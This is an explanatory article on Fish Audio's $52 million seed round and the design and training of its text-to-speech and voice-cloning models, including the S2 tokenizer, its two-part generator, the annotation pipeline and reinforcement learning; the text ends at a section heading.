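# Fish Audio's $52 million seed round and its AI voice models

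## The funding round and the company

Fish Audio, a company in Palo Alto, California, makes AI models for speech. Its main product is text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio. The same models do voice cloning, speaking in a particular person's voice based on a short recording. They also supply the voices for voice agents, AI systems that talk with callers and can carry out tasks such as booking an appointment or refunding an order. On 28 July 2026, the company announced that it had raised $52 million in a seed round.

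Two venture capital firms, Coreline Ventures and Capital Today, led the round. In its press release, Fish Audio (2026) listed seven more firms as participants: 359 Capital, Play Time, HF0, 645 Ventures, Parable, Carya Venture Partners and Alphalist Partners. It also mentioned unnamed "angel" investors, individuals who put in their own money. The company plans to spend the money on a sales team for large customers, tools for developers, and models beyond text-to-speech, including language models that work directly with sound.

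A seed round is a startup's early round of outside investment, normally the one before a larger "Series A". Investors at that stage usually back a small team with a prototype and few paying customers, but no rule fixes the size of a seed round, and the company picks the label. Fish Audio already counted more than 8 million users and $21 million in annual recurring revenue when it announced the deal. The Next Web's *Fish Audio gives its voice AI away, and charges for the latency* therefore describes it as "a round it still calls a seed".

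Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current income from subscriptions and contracts, scaled up to a year. An ARR of $21 million means about $1.75 million a month at the time of measurement. A fast-growing business will have taken in much less than its ARR over the previous twelve months.

The customers fall roughly into two groups. Individual creators use the website to narrate videos, make audiobooks or give voices to game characters, and they can draw on a community library of more than two million voices. Businesses build the models into their own products. They include HeyGen, which makes video avatars, and LiveKit and Retell, which sell technology for voice agents. Sunil (2026), in *Fish Audio raises $50M in seed funding to build AI voice models*, relays remarks from TechCrunch in which Rissa Cao, the chief executive, said that an avatar company wants realism, a game studio wants expressive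 characters, and a voice-agent company wants speech that starts quickly and still sounds natural on a call.

Fish Audio put the round at $52 million in its press release and in Cao's blog post, *5 Models, 22 People, 1 Year* (2026), dated 27 July. SiliconANGLE's *Fish Audio makes a splash after raising $52M seed funding* (2026) gives the same figure. TechCrunch, which reported the deal first, and Sunil both have $50 million in their headlines, probably because they rounded. Sunil's list of investors also differs from the company's: it includes Bayhouse Ventures and omits 645 Ventures. The company is in the best position to know who invested, so its list is safer, although the blog post has "Alphaist" where the press release has "Alphalist".

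### How the company began

Fish Audio grew out of the spare-time work of Shijia Liao, now its chief scientist. Liao studied at the University of Maryland and then worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, where he contributed to research on models that interpret video and images, according to his conference biography, AI Engineer's *Shijia Liao*. He watched VTubers, online performers who appear on screen as animated characters, and found the synthetic voices in their streams lifeless. He started training speech models in his bedroom on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells mainly to gamers but that can also train small neural networks.

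Liao was already experienced. In its 2025 press release for the S1 speech model, Hanabi AI, the corporation behind Fish Audio, credited him with more than seven years in the field. It also credited him with leading or contributing to So-VITS-SVC, GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2, openly available models for synthetic speech and singing that already had a wide following. The single graphics card shows how little hardware the first models needed, but it is weaker evidence of how much expertise they needed.

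Liao released the result, Fish Speech, on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Game developers, anime fans and people who dub characters for fun started using it. By July 2026 the project had more than 31,000 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. The count gives a fair idea of developers' interest, but not of how many of them run the software.

Cao worked on voice AI at Amazon Alexa and Meta before coming to Fish Audio. In the blog post, she said this work had taught her that a voice built to read text aloud never learns to perform it. She argues that getting the words right and getting the delivery right are separate problems, and that most of the industry had worked only on the words.

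Hanabi AI described Liao as "founder and CEO" in its press release for S1 and did not mention Cao. By July 2026 she was chief executive and he was chief scientist, and the company described both as co-founders. Zhizhuo Zhou, a Stanford researcher on image and 3D generation, is a third co-founder, identified as such by Fish Audio (2025) beneath a post he wrote about S1. *Fish Audio's S3 Pro ranks first on a voice AI pronunciation benchmark* (Turner, 2026) also includes a photograph of "three co-founders". Accounts of the early headcount differ slightly too. Cao wrote that the team grew from 3 people to 22 in a year, while Hanabi AI had earlier referred to a founding team of four.

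Fish Audio's terms and licences use three company names, of which Hanabi AI Inc., a Delaware corporation, is the best supported as the legal name. Fish Audio's *Terms of Use* (2024) lists Hanabi AI as the service provider, and SiliconANGLE still gave it as the company's official name in July 2026. In 2025 Hanabi AI described itself as having two divisions, a research lab called OpenAudio and a product arm called Fish Audio. "Fish Audio, Inc." is the party to the terms that Fish Audio (2025) set for its affiliate programme, which pays people to promote the product. "39 AI, Inc." holds the copyright in the research licence that Fish Audio (2026) attached to its S2 model. The three could be successive names for one corporation or the names of related ones.

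### What counts as the first year

Fish Audio timed the funding news to what it called its first anniversary, and said it was founded in 2025. Cao wrote that the company had been "a hobby project started from our living room" a year earlier, and had since gone from zero to $21 million in annual recurring revenue.

Older documents do not fit that account. The terms of use that took effect on 18 August 2024 already allowed paying customers to use the service commercially. Hanabi AI reported that its annualised revenue rose from $400,000 to more than $5 million between January and April 2025, while its monthly users rose from 50,000 to 420,000. A service of that size is hardly a hobby project, and it almost certainly had revenue in the summer of 2025.

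Other starting dates have been given, each matching a different event. SiliconANGLE dated the launch to 2023, which matches the first public release of Fish Speech that December. An unpublished Wikipedia article on the company starts from April 2024, when version 1.0 of Fish Speech came out. The year 2025 matches the release of S1 that June, which the company describes as a rebrand from Fish Speech to Fish Audio. The company probably counts from this "launch", although its website was using the Fish Audio name by August 2024 and late July is several weeks past the anniversary of S1.

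So "first year" is best read as the first year of the current brand and its model line. Recurring revenue roughly quadrupled in the fifteen months from April 2025, based on the company's own figure for that month. That is still fast, but slower than growing from zero to $21 million in twelve months.

### Money before July 2026

Fish Audio probably had outside money before the seed round. HF0, one of the round's participants, runs a residency programme for startup founders, and Fish Audio went through it. Liao spoke in AI Engineer's *The Next Unicorns*, a 2025 conference session for startups from the HF0 Residency. Wikipedia's unpublished *Draft:Fish Audio* (2025) says the company was admitted in March 2025 and cites a Bloomberg article from that April. Wikipedia's editors declined the draft twice, once for inadequate sourcing and once because it looked machine-written, so the month is plausible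 but uncertain.

Programmes like this commonly take a stake in the companies they admit. The investment firm F4 Fund wrote in a profile of HF0 that HF0 makes both residency and follow-on investments, and listed Fish Audio's July 2026 round among HF0's recent deals. If the usual pattern held, HF0 already owned a small part of the company and added to it in July. Cao's thanks to the angels "who put money in when there wasn't much to look at" also suggest earlier investments. Neither the press release nor the blog post gives an amount for any earlier investment or makes clear whether the $52 million includes it.

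Cao told TechCrunch, as Sunil reported, that Fish Audio had run efficiently and did not need funding while it offered only an open-source project and plans for creators. She said the company sought funding to build more advanced models and serve large businesses, at a time when investors were already showing interest.

### The models, from Fish Speech to S3 Pro

Some of Fish Audio's model names overlap. The dates below come from Fish Audio's (2026) release history for developers. "Open weights" means that anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, though the licence may restrict commercial use. "Hosted" means that the model runs on the company's computers and customers use it through the website or an API, which lets their own software send requests.

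| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2023 | Fish Speech 0.2.0 | First public release, for Chinese, English and Japanese |
| 30 April 2024 | Fish Speech 1.0 | New sound-generating components; audio that starts playing before the whole passage is ready |
| 12 September 2024 | Fish Speech 1.4 | Better audio quality and faster generation |
| 21 December 2024 | Fish Speech 1.5 | Revised model design |
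| June 2025 | S1 | Hosted model with 4 billion parameters and markers for emotion; a smaller version, S1-mini, with open weights |
| March 2026 | S2 Pro | Open weights; stage directions in ordinary words, dialogue between several speakers, more than 80 languages |
| 23 June 2026 | S2.1 Pro | Hosted; higher quality and speed than S2 Pro, 83 languages |
| 13 October 2026 | Drama 3 | Hosted; plain-language direction of tone, pacing and character |
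| 2 December 2026 | S3 Pro | Hosted; now the company's recommended model, with a shorter delay before the first sound |

Hanabi AI released S1 in June 2025 as "OpenAudio S1", named after the research lab, and later moved it under the Fish Audio name. Zhou's post announcing the launch is dated 20 November 2025, about five months after the model became available. Fish Audio will retire S1 on 31 December 2026 and send any remaining requests for it to S3 Pro.

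When Fish Audio announced its funding, its flagship model was S2.1 Pro, which it was offering free to developers through the end of August. Statements from July about its "most recent model" therefore refer to S2.1 Pro. S3 Pro replaced it as the recommended model a little over four months later. S3 Pro is for businesses that need names, addresses and account numbers read correctly in live calls, while Drama 3 is a separate line for directed performance.

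Liao was first author of a 2024 paper on Fish Speech that introduced what he and his colleagues call a dual-autoregressive design, in which one network works through the speech moment by moment and a second fills in the detail of the sound at each moment. The company's researchers kept that design for S1 and S2, according to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026). In S2, the first network has about 4 billion parameters and the second has only four layers.

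## How the model turns text into a chosen voice

S2 is the latest Fish Audio model with a full technical report. Suppose a customer wants S2 to say "I read your letter last night" in an actress's voice. The customer sends S2 the text and a reference clip, a short recording of the actress. An audio tokenizer turns the clip into a string of whole numbers. A generator uses those numbers and the text to predict a new string of numbers for the sentence, which the tokenizer's decoder turns into sound.

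Representing sound as numbers lets Fish Audio build on language models, which predict the next item from a fixed vocabulary. Sound has no such vocabulary, so the tokenizer has to supply one.

### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave. S2 works at 44.1 kHz, or 44,100 measurements a second, the same rate as a CD. The example sentence takes about two seconds to say, so a recording of it contains about 88,200 measurements, far too many for a large model to predict one at a time.

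The tokenizer shortens the list of measurements. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* says Fish Audio's researchers started from the Descript Audio Codec, an existing system for compressing sound that condenses every 512 measurements into one time step. They added layers that condense four of those steps into one, so each final step covers 2,048 measurements. At 44,100 measurements a second, that gives about 21.5 steps a second, each covering about 46 milliseconds. The example sentence takes 43 steps.

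The encoder, which is the first half of the tokenizer, turns each slice of audio into a vector, a row of decimal numbers that describes the sound. The tokenizer then replaces the vector with ten entries, one from each of ten codebooks, which are lists of vectors it learned in training. Each entry's number in its codebook is an audio token, so ten tokens describe each slice.

The method for choosing the entries is residual vector quantization. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one corrects part of the error that remains. Write $z$ for the original vector, $r_k$ for the error still left when codebook $k$ has its turn, and $c_k$ for the entry in that codebook closest to $r_k$. Then

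$$r_0 = z, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - c_k, \qquad \hat{z} = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_9,$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the approximation that the decoder works from.

Suppose the value is a single number, 7.4. The closest entry in a list of 0, 5 and 10 is 5, which leaves 2.4. The closest entry to 2.4 in a second list of −2, 0 and 2 is 2, which leaves 0.4. The closest entry to 0.4 in a third list of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 is 0.3, which leaves 0.1. The three chosen entries add up to 7.3, close to the original, and the three lists, with nine entries in total, can express 27 different values. S2 does the same with ten much longer lists of vectors.

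Fish Audio's researchers also trained the first codebook to record what the speaker is saying. They gave the tokenizer an extra training task, which was to use only the first codebook's entries to predict the internal state of w2v-BERT 2.0, a Meta speech model that has learned to represent the sounds and words in a recording. The tokenizer could do this well only if the first token, which the researchers call the semantic token, held that information. The other nine tokens hold progressively finer acoustic detail, such as the texture of the voice. The first token probably keeps some trace of the speaker too, since it is also the coarsest approximation of the sound.

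The tokenizer was also designed for live use. It uses only past sound, so the decoder can play the start of a sentence while the generator is still producing the rest. The window of past sound has a fixed length, so memory use doesn't grow during a long recording.

The decoder follows EVA-GAN, a design Liao worked on at Nvidia. The tokenizer was trained against three discriminators, networks that learn to tell real recordings from reconstructed ones. As they improved, the tokenizer had to produce reconstructions they could no longer pick out. The whole tokenizer has 446 million parameters.

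This compresses the sound heavily. The first codebook has 4,096 entries, so 12 bits are enough to identify one. If the other nine were the same size, a second of speech would take about 2,600 bits, compared with roughly 700,000 for a single channel of CD audio. Rounding sound to fixed lists loses some detail, so some newer speech models predict continuous values instead.

### The two-part generator

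The larger of S2's two networks is a 4-billion-parameter language model that Fish Audio's researchers call the Slow AR. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next prediction. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B, a text model from Alibaba, and added 4,096 audio tokens to its vocabulary, one for each entry in the first codebook. This lets the model continue text with sound much as it would with more text.

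A text model brings knowledge that a speech system would otherwise have to get from rules. In the example sentence, "last night" shows that "read" should rhyme with "bed". Traditional TTS software uses dictionaries and rules to convert spelling into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, before it produces any audio. *Fish-Speech* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued that this step handles context-dependent pronunciations badly and is hard to extend because each language needs separate rules. The paper's system instead uses a language model to work out the pronunciation from the text, and S2 takes the same approach.

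For each of the 43 time steps, the Slow AR chooses the semantic token, which roughly determines the next speech sound and its place in the rhythm and melody of the sentence. It draws the token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same text can sound slightly different each time. The number of steps a word takes up determines how long it lasts.

A smaller network, the Fast AR, fills in the other nine tokens. Its four layers have 400 million parameters, according to Fish Audio. The network receives the semantic token and the Slow AR's hidden state, a vector that summarizes the larger model's input so far. It uses these to predict the token for the second codebook, adds that token to its input to predict the third, and continues through the tenth. This order suits residual quantization because each correction depends on the choices before it.

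Once all ten tokens exist, S2 combines them into one vector, which becomes the Slow AR's input at the next time step:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{e}_t^{\text{LM}} + \sum_{k=0}^{9} \mathbf{E}^{(k)}\big[q_t^{(k)}\big]$$

Here $q_t^{(k)}$ is the token from codebook $k$ at time step $t$, with the codebooks numbered from 0 to 9. The table $\mathbf{E}^{(k)}$ converts that token into a vector of the size the Slow AR uses, and $\mathbf{e}_t^{\text{LM}}$ is the vector for the semantic token in the language model's own vocabulary. The semantic token therefore contributes two separately learned vectors, and the sum has eleven terms. Adding the vectors keeps the input to one position per time step and gives the Slow AR the full sound produced so far, although it chooses only one token in ten.

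The simplest alternative would be to put the tokens from all ten layers in one sequence and have the large model predict each of them. Ten seconds of speech has about 215 time steps, so the large model would need about 2,150 steps instead of 215. S2's design reduces computation by less than tenfold, because the Fast AR still makes nine predictions per time step. As a rough measure, S2 uses 4 billion parameters once and 400 million parameters nine times per time step, or 7.6 billion in all, compared with 40 billion for ten passes through the large model.

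The shorter sequence also leaves room for longer speech. A language model can take in only a limited number of positions at once, called its context. Fish Audio's researchers trained S2 with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, enough for nearly 13 minutes of sound. If the layers were laid end to end, the same context would hold only 76 seconds. Both figures are upper limits, because the text and the reference clip also take up space. The researchers give a lower maximum, 8,192 tokens or a little over six minutes, when they describe their test of long speech, and they aimed for samples of about three minutes at most. Their evidence that the voice stays stable therefore covers only a few minutes, well short of an audiobook chapter.

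Other teams have adopted the same split. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined a text model of half a billion parameters with a four-layer second network, again with ten codebooks and 21.5 time steps a second. Their second network predicts the nine remaining tokens all at once, which avoids extra sequential steps but means that no token can depend on the exact choice made for another. They still report strong results for clear pronunciation and likeness to the reference voice. S2's one-by-one order may therefore not be essential, although the two models' training also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

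### How a reference clip becomes a clone

Without a reference clip, the generator could read the sentence in any plausible voice. To reproduce the actress's voice, the tokenizer converts her clip into tokens, and S2 places them in the system prompt, the part of a language model's input that comes before the user's request. Fish Audio's release notes, *fishaudio/fish-speech v2.0.0-beta*, give a clip length of 10 to 30 seconds, or about 215 to 650 time steps. The user can also supply a transcript, which helps the model match the actress's sounds to her words. The sample request in *FishAudio S2 Pro*, SGLang's guide to running the model on its serving software, includes one.

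S2 then generates the new sentence as a continuation of that input. Language models tend to continue a passage in the style in which it began, so after a stretch of the actress's voice, the most probable next sounds are more of her voice. This doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas older cloning methods usually trained the model further on recordings of each new speaker, which took time and much more audio.

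The feedback equation also matters for cloning. Much of what makes a voice recognisable is in the nine acoustic tokens, and the Slow AR would not get that information if it received only the semantic token from each slice of the clip. The Fast AR works on one time step at a time and has no direct access to the clip, so information about the actress's voice can reach it only through the Slow AR's hidden state or the semantic token.

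S2 learned to copy voices during training, when Fish Audio's researchers put reference clips in its prompts. They graded it only on what came after the clip, to keep it from memorising the clips. Cai and colleagues trained a model on pairs of recordings by the same speaker, with one as the reference and the other as the target. S2's training examples were probably similar. A model can predict the target more accurately if it has picked up the speaker's voice from the reference, so this training rewards imitation even of speakers new to the model.

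A cloned voice is therefore a small piece of data and doesn't need its own copy of the model. A 30-second clip becomes about 6,500 tokens, which take up less than 10 kilobytes if no codebook has more than 4,096 entries. This small size helps explain how the community library can hold so many voices.

In S1, the reference audio came with the user's input, but in S2 it comes at the very start, so all requests for the same voice begin with the same tokens. The servers can store the results of processing those tokens and reuse them, which shortens the delay before speech starts.

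A short clip captures only part of how a person speaks. If the actress speaks calmly throughout, S2 has to estimate how she would sound when shouting, based on the other speakers in its training data. The tokens also represent everything audible in the clip, so an echo or a refrigerator's hum can end up in the clone.

### Several speakers in one generation

A script for S2 can include more than one speaker. The writer puts a numbered speaker marker before each turn, for example 0 for the actress and 1 for her co-star. S2 generates the whole exchange in a single pass, changing voice where the number changes. Fish Audio trained it to do this on transcripts in which another of the company's models had marked the speaker turns.

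Customers could instead generate each line separately and join the files, but S2 would then produce each line without the others as context. In a single pass, S2 has the actress's line in context, as both text and sound, when it generates the co-star's reply. If she whispered, the reply can reflect that. S2 also predicts the pause between the two lines.

The speakers have to share one context, however, and two 30-second clips would take up about 1,300 positions before the dialogue starts. Mistakes can also spread, because a turn in the wrong voice becomes part of the input for every later turn. Fish Audio's researchers evidently took this risk seriously, since they penalised wrong speaker labels much more heavily than ordinary errors in the last stage of training. The objective tests in their report cover voice cloning, different languages and long passages, but not dialogue, so there is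 less evidence of how reliably S2 keeps two speakers apart.

Multi-speaker generation reached Fish Audio's own service later than the downloadable model. In a guide to S2's inline tags, the company listed it as coming soon to its website and API. Fish Audio's release history lists it for S2.1 Pro and S3 Pro.

### What changed after the 2024 design

Most of the changes since the 2024 paper by Liao and colleagues concern the parts around the slow and fast networks.

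| Part | Fish-Speech, 2024 | S2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Grouped finite scalar quantization | Residual vector quantization, with a semantic first codebook |
| Generator | Slow and fast Transformers | Qwen3-4B and a four-layer fast network |
| Sound decoder | Firefly-GAN, an extension of EVA-GAN | EVA-GAN structure in a modified Descript codec |
| Training audio | About 720,000 hours | More than 10 million hours |

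Grouped finite scalar quantization divides each vector into groups and rounds every number in a group to the nearest level on a fixed scale. The groups are independent, so none corrects the error left by another. Liao and colleagues chose this method partly because it used nearly all the available codes, whereas learned codebooks often contain many entries that a model rarely uses. They also reported that it beat residual quantization in an internal comparison.

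Fish Audio nevertheless switched to residual quantization with S1 in 2025. *Introducing S1* describes a codec similar to Descript's and a language model with the Qwen3 architecture, and S2 kept both. The semantic token is a likely reason for the switch. Unlike independent groups, the layers in residual quantization have a natural order, so the researchers could train the first layer to hold the words and leave the finer detail to the rest.

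The evidence for the 2024 design was modest. Liao and colleagues tested cloning on 300 generated samples, 30 for each of ten speakers, against three other systems. Transcription software got 6.89% of the words wrong in Fish-Speech's output and 9.22% in recordings of real people. The researchers took this as strong evidence of good cloning, but it mainly shows clear articulation, and an accurate clone of someone who mumbles should be hard to transcribe too. CosyVoice, a rival model, scored higher than Fish-Speech on both measures of likeness to the speaker. F5-TTS, another rival, scored higher on one of them, although the researchers describe Fish-Speech as significantly better than F5-TTS. Fish-Speech did better in the listening test, where people with no background in audio gave it 4.05 out of 5, the highest score of the four systems.

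### Drama 3 and S3 Pro

Fish Audio's *Choose a Model* shows that the company's current models, S3 Pro, Drama 3 and Live 3, descend from S2.1 Pro. Live 3 is a series for conversations in which the model listens while it speaks. This lineage suggests that the company built on its earlier work, but it does not show how much of S2's design remains.

Cao (2026) writes in *Fish Audio S3 Pro* that S3 Pro has the same architecture as Drama 3 and that almost everything new in it concerns reading real-world text correctly. Any structural change since S2.1 Pro therefore probably arrived with Drama 3. S3 Pro's gains in accuracy must come mostly from something other than architecture, such as its training or how text is processed before it reaches the model. Fish Audio's service spells out numbers, dates, units and symbols before synthesis, so an amount such as "$40" can reach the model as words. Since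 October, customers have been able to specify which language's rules the service should use.

Phonemes have also returned as an option. Since November, customers have been able to specify a word's exact pronunciation for Drama 3 in the International Phonetic Alphabet, either in the text or in a pronunciation dictionary. The language model still infers how to pronounce ordinary words from context, as in the 2024 design, but a business can override it for a product name or a surname.

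Drama 3 can also repair existing recordings. If the actress said "your letter" when she should have said "your email", the customer sends the recording and the corrected transcript and marks the part to replace. Drama 3 regenerates only that part, taking the voice from the audio around it. The S2 report describes a model that works strictly from past to future, but a convincing repair has to lead smoothly into the words that follow. A new architecture could do this, and so could a model like S2 if the later audio came first in its prompt, so it is unclear which approach the company took. Customers can mark the part to replace in frames as well as in seconds, which suggests that Drama 3 still divides sound into equal time steps.

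The figure of 215 large-model steps for ten seconds of speech applies to S2 and may not hold for Drama 3 or S3 Pro. The release history gives no parameter count, number of codebooks or frame rate for either model.

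## How the models are trained and take direction

The line "I read your letter last night" could be a threat, an apology or the start of a love scene, and each needs a different pace, pitch and volume. An actress can pronounce every word correctly and still get the line wrong, because the words alone don't indicate which one the writer meant.

Runware, which hosts Fish Audio's models for developers, includes two recordings of "I just found out I got the job" in its guide to emotional speech. The first was generated without direction and sounds neutral. The second, generated with the note [excited] before the sentence, sounds more energetic, but its text also ends in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop, which may explain some of the difference.

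Training on plain transcripts encourages this flatness. Similar sentences appear in the training data with many different deliveries, and the transcripts don't include the reasons for the differences. The model can therefore learn only which deliveries are common, and most recorded speech is fairly even. Word error rate, the usual test of TTS, doesn't detect the problem because it counts only wrong words. In Fish Audio's funding post, Cao wrote that the weakness shows by about the tenth sentence. That is plausible, since a listener may think one neutral sentence is deliberate but will rarely think so after ten in a row.

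For S2, Fish Audio's researchers added the missing information to the transcripts, as notes on how the speaker said the words.

### Turning recordings into annotated scripts

People could not write such notes for millions of hours of speech, so the researchers automated the work. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* describes three stages.

In the first, software separates voices from music and background noise. A second program then finds where speech starts and stops, and cuts the recording into single utterances.

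In the next stage, a speech quality model scores each utterance for background noise, recording quality, intelligibility and whether the speaker stays the same. The pipeline discards low-scoring clips, such as those with overlapping voices or leftover music. Clips in which the speaker changes would train S2 to switch voices mid-sentence. The quality model is a small scoring network on top of w2v-BERT 2.0, the Meta model that also guided the tokenizer's first codebook. Fish Audio trained the quality model on thousands of hours of first-stage audio that human annotators had rated.

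The last stage produces the transcript. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that accepts sound as well as text, to write down the words, the changes of speaker and the manner of speaking in one pass. The fine-tuned model keeps hesitations and puts notes such as [inhale], [emphasis], [prolonged laugh] and [in a hurry] in square brackets where they apply.

This transcription model also needed annotated examples, which the researchers got from video. Software proposed labels and people checked them. Video probably helps because a speaker's face can show whether a catch in the voice is a laugh or a sob. The technical report also cites Miku-PAL, a 2025 method for labelling emotion from several kinds of input, two of whose three inventors worked on S2. People supplied or checked the examples used to train both models, so the researchers' claim that their annotation scales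 up without human intervention is true only of the bulk of the audio.

### What S2 learns from one line

Imagine that the training audio includes the actress's line, and that she takes a breath first and drops to a whisper at the end. The finished transcript might read:

> [inhale] I read your letter [whispering] last night.

S2 receives this text, followed by the audio tokens of the recording, and has to predict each token from everything before it. For the larger network, the training objective is

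$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}} = -\sum_t m_t\,\lambda_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token, and $\lambda_t$ is a weight. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the system prompt and the reference clip, which therefore don't count, and 1 for everything else. Training changes the parameters to make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}}$ smaller.

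Up to "letter", the tokens represent ordinary speech. For "last night", they represent a whisper, in which the vocal cords don't vibrate and the sound is mostly breath. Without the note, S2 could hardly predict the change and might give the correct token a probability of 0.02, which adds 3.9 to the sum. If S2 has linked the word "whispering" to breathy sound, the probability might be 0.5, which adds 0.7. These numbers are invented, but they show why training favours the link. Over many examples with different speakers and words, S2 learns that the note changes the sound of whatever follows it, in any voice.

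The notes are ordinary text. S2 has no special token for whispering, so it receives the word in the same form that Qwen3-4B learned from written language. S2 can also respond to phrases that were rare or absent in its training audio, probably because a text model already represents words like "hushed" and "whispering" as related. In its launch post for S2, Fish Audio (2026) gives [whisper in small voice] and [professional broadcast tone] as examples of directions users can write.

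### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The researchers train the tokenizer first, for a million steps, and then the generator. The generator starts with pre-training, the long stage in which it learns from as much speech as possible. S2's pre-training used more than 10 million hours of raw audio, or over 1,100 years of continuous sound, in about 80 languages and dialects. Fish Audio put the figure for S1 at more than 2 million hours.

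The S2 launch post gives the number of languages as about 50 instead of 80, possibly because it leaves out dialects. The word "raw" suggests that the 10 million hours are the total before filtering, in which case S2 was trained on fewer hours.

Training a text model on sound can make it worse at handling text. The researchers limited that risk by adjusting the text parameters in smaller steps than the new audio parts. They also gave the new audio tokens starting values that statistically resemble those of existing words, so the network could process them from the start. Pre-training began with shorter contexts and later doubled their length so that S2 could learn from long passages and conversations.

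During pre-training, the smaller network also had to predict the semantic token, which in normal use it receives from the larger network. This taught it to extract information from the larger network's hidden state.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to make S2 more expressive and easier to direct, continuing its training on internal recordings they had selected for quality and labelled. They don't give the size of this collection. They also dropped the small network's extra exercise and gave more weight to the coarser acoustic codebooks, which have the greatest effect on what listeners hear.

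### Reinforcement learning

Up to this point, S2 has learned to predict real recordings one token at a time. In use, it continues from its own output, so small errors can build up. It may skip a word, add one that isn't in the script or drift from the cloned voice. In reinforcement learning, S2 generates complete passages, and other models score them. The reward has three parts.

| Part of the reward | Source of the score | Faults that lower it |
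|---|---|---|
| Words and directions | The pipeline's transcription model transcribes the new audio, for comparison with the script | Missing or invented words, ignored directions |
| Sound quality | The pipeline's speech quality model | Noise and artefacts |
| Voice similarity | An outside voiceprint model, which compares the new audio with the reference voice | A voice that doesn't match |

If S2 speaks "last night" at full volume, the new transcript will lack the [whispering] note. The researchers added a penalty for missed directions, so S2 can't get a full score just by saying the right words. They don't publish the weights of the score's three parts, so it is unclear how much likeness to the speaker S2 could trade for a better whisper.

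A reward means little without something to compare it with, because some scripts are harder than others. S2 therefore generates several versions of the same script, and each version's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

If four versions of the actress's line earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. Training makes the choices in the first version more likely, those in the second slightly more likely, and those in the fourth less likely. The third has no effect on this part of the update. If all four had scored 0.9, every advantage would be zero.

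This method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common in training language models. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, would need another large network to estimate the expected reward, and that takes too much memory with sequences as long as speech. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, which takes almost no extra computation once the versions exist.

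Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Fish Audio's researchers left that step out. A second group might have rewards of 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.57. Its average is also 0.6, but the versions are almost equally good, so the advantages run only from +0.02 to −0.03. Dividing them would stretch that range to about +1.1 to −1.6, nearly the same as the first group's +1.2 to −1.6, and S2 would learn as much from trivial differences as from a serious mistake.

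The feedback is coarse because all the tokens in a version share one advantage. A missed whisper lowers the score for every time step in the passage, including the ones that were fine. The choices that lowered the score become clear only over many versions.

The researchers also limited how far this stage could change S2. They added a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and they trained only a small set of added parameters in some of the network's layers. Without such limits, a generator can produce odd sounds that still score well.

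### The same models as filter and judge

Two of the three scores come from the same models that filtered and annotated the training data. Fish Audio presents this as one of S2's main advances over systems whose developers build data filters and reward models separately. In those systems, a filter might accept breathy, intimate recordings, and a reward model might then penalise the generator for sounding like them. Using the same models for both tasks applies the same standard in the first and last stages of training.

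It can also preserve the first stage's mistakes. Suppose the transcription model regularly labels nervous laughter as [chuckling]. S2 would learn from those annotations to laugh nervously wherever a script has [chuckling]. During reinforcement learning, the transcription model would again label that laugh [chuckling], which would match the script, so S2 would get a full score. Similarly, a quality model that scored whispers too low because they are faint would remove them from the training data and later lower the reward for producing them. Both cases are hypothetical, but nothing inside the training loop would reveal such errors.

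Fish Audio's claim that reuse removes the mismatch "by construction" is also too strong. The quality model was trained on recordings of people, but in reinforcement learning it scores synthetic speech, which can have faults that no recording has. The researchers show that the total reward rose steadily and then levelled off. This is good evidence that S2 learned to get higher scores from the scoring models, but weaker evidence that listeners would prefer the result.

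The design includes some outside checks. People rated the clips behind the quality model and verified the labels behind the transcription model, and the voiceprint model isn't part of the pipeline. But the tokenizer and the quality model both rely on w2v-BERT 2.0, and the generator and the transcription model both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so each pair may share some weaknesses.

A direct test of how the reuse affects S2 would compare it with a version trained on separate reward models, but the published evaluation compares S2 only with S1 and other companies' systems. The company's own test of how well S2 follows directions is not fully independent, because the pipeline drafted the test's annotations, which human experts then corrected.

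### Where the audio came from

The technical report states how much audio was used for training, roughly how many languages it covers and how it was processed, but not where the recordings came from. It therefore doesn't show whether the speakers agreed to this use.

Fish Audio almost certainly gathered existing recordings instead of commissioning new ones. A person who recorded eight hours of speech a day, 250 days a year, would produce 2,000 hours, so 10 million hours would take 5,000 people a full year. The company had 22 employees in July 2026. The pipeline also suggests existing recordings, because it includes software to remove music and overlapping voices, which studio recordings of single speakers would hardly need but films, podcasts, live streams and online videos would. The researchers also used video to label emotions, which shows that they had a supply of footage with speech.

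To test how well its models follow directions, Fish Audio used English dialogue from MELD, a research dataset based on the television series *Friends*, and Chinese lines from a fan-made collection of game characters' voices. These sources are public, but their use in a test doesn't show that similar material was in the training set.

Customers may be another source of training data. Cao wrote in the funding post that Fish Audio runs "post-training on real user preferences", so the model improves as more people use it. She credited this training for the company's results with accented English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

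The post doesn't explain what counts as a preference. It could be a rating, a choice between two versions or the version a user downloads. The technical report's account of reinforcement learning doesn't mention customers' choices, and all three scores it describes come from models. The human ratings behind the quality model could include some from users, since the researchers call its score an "acoustic preference reward". Cao could also have meant S1, which Fish Audio trained with human feedback, or S2.1 Pro, which came out after the technical report. Large customers can ask for zero data retention, which presumably prevents Fish Audio from keeping their audio for training.

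### Writing directions, and the figure of 15,000

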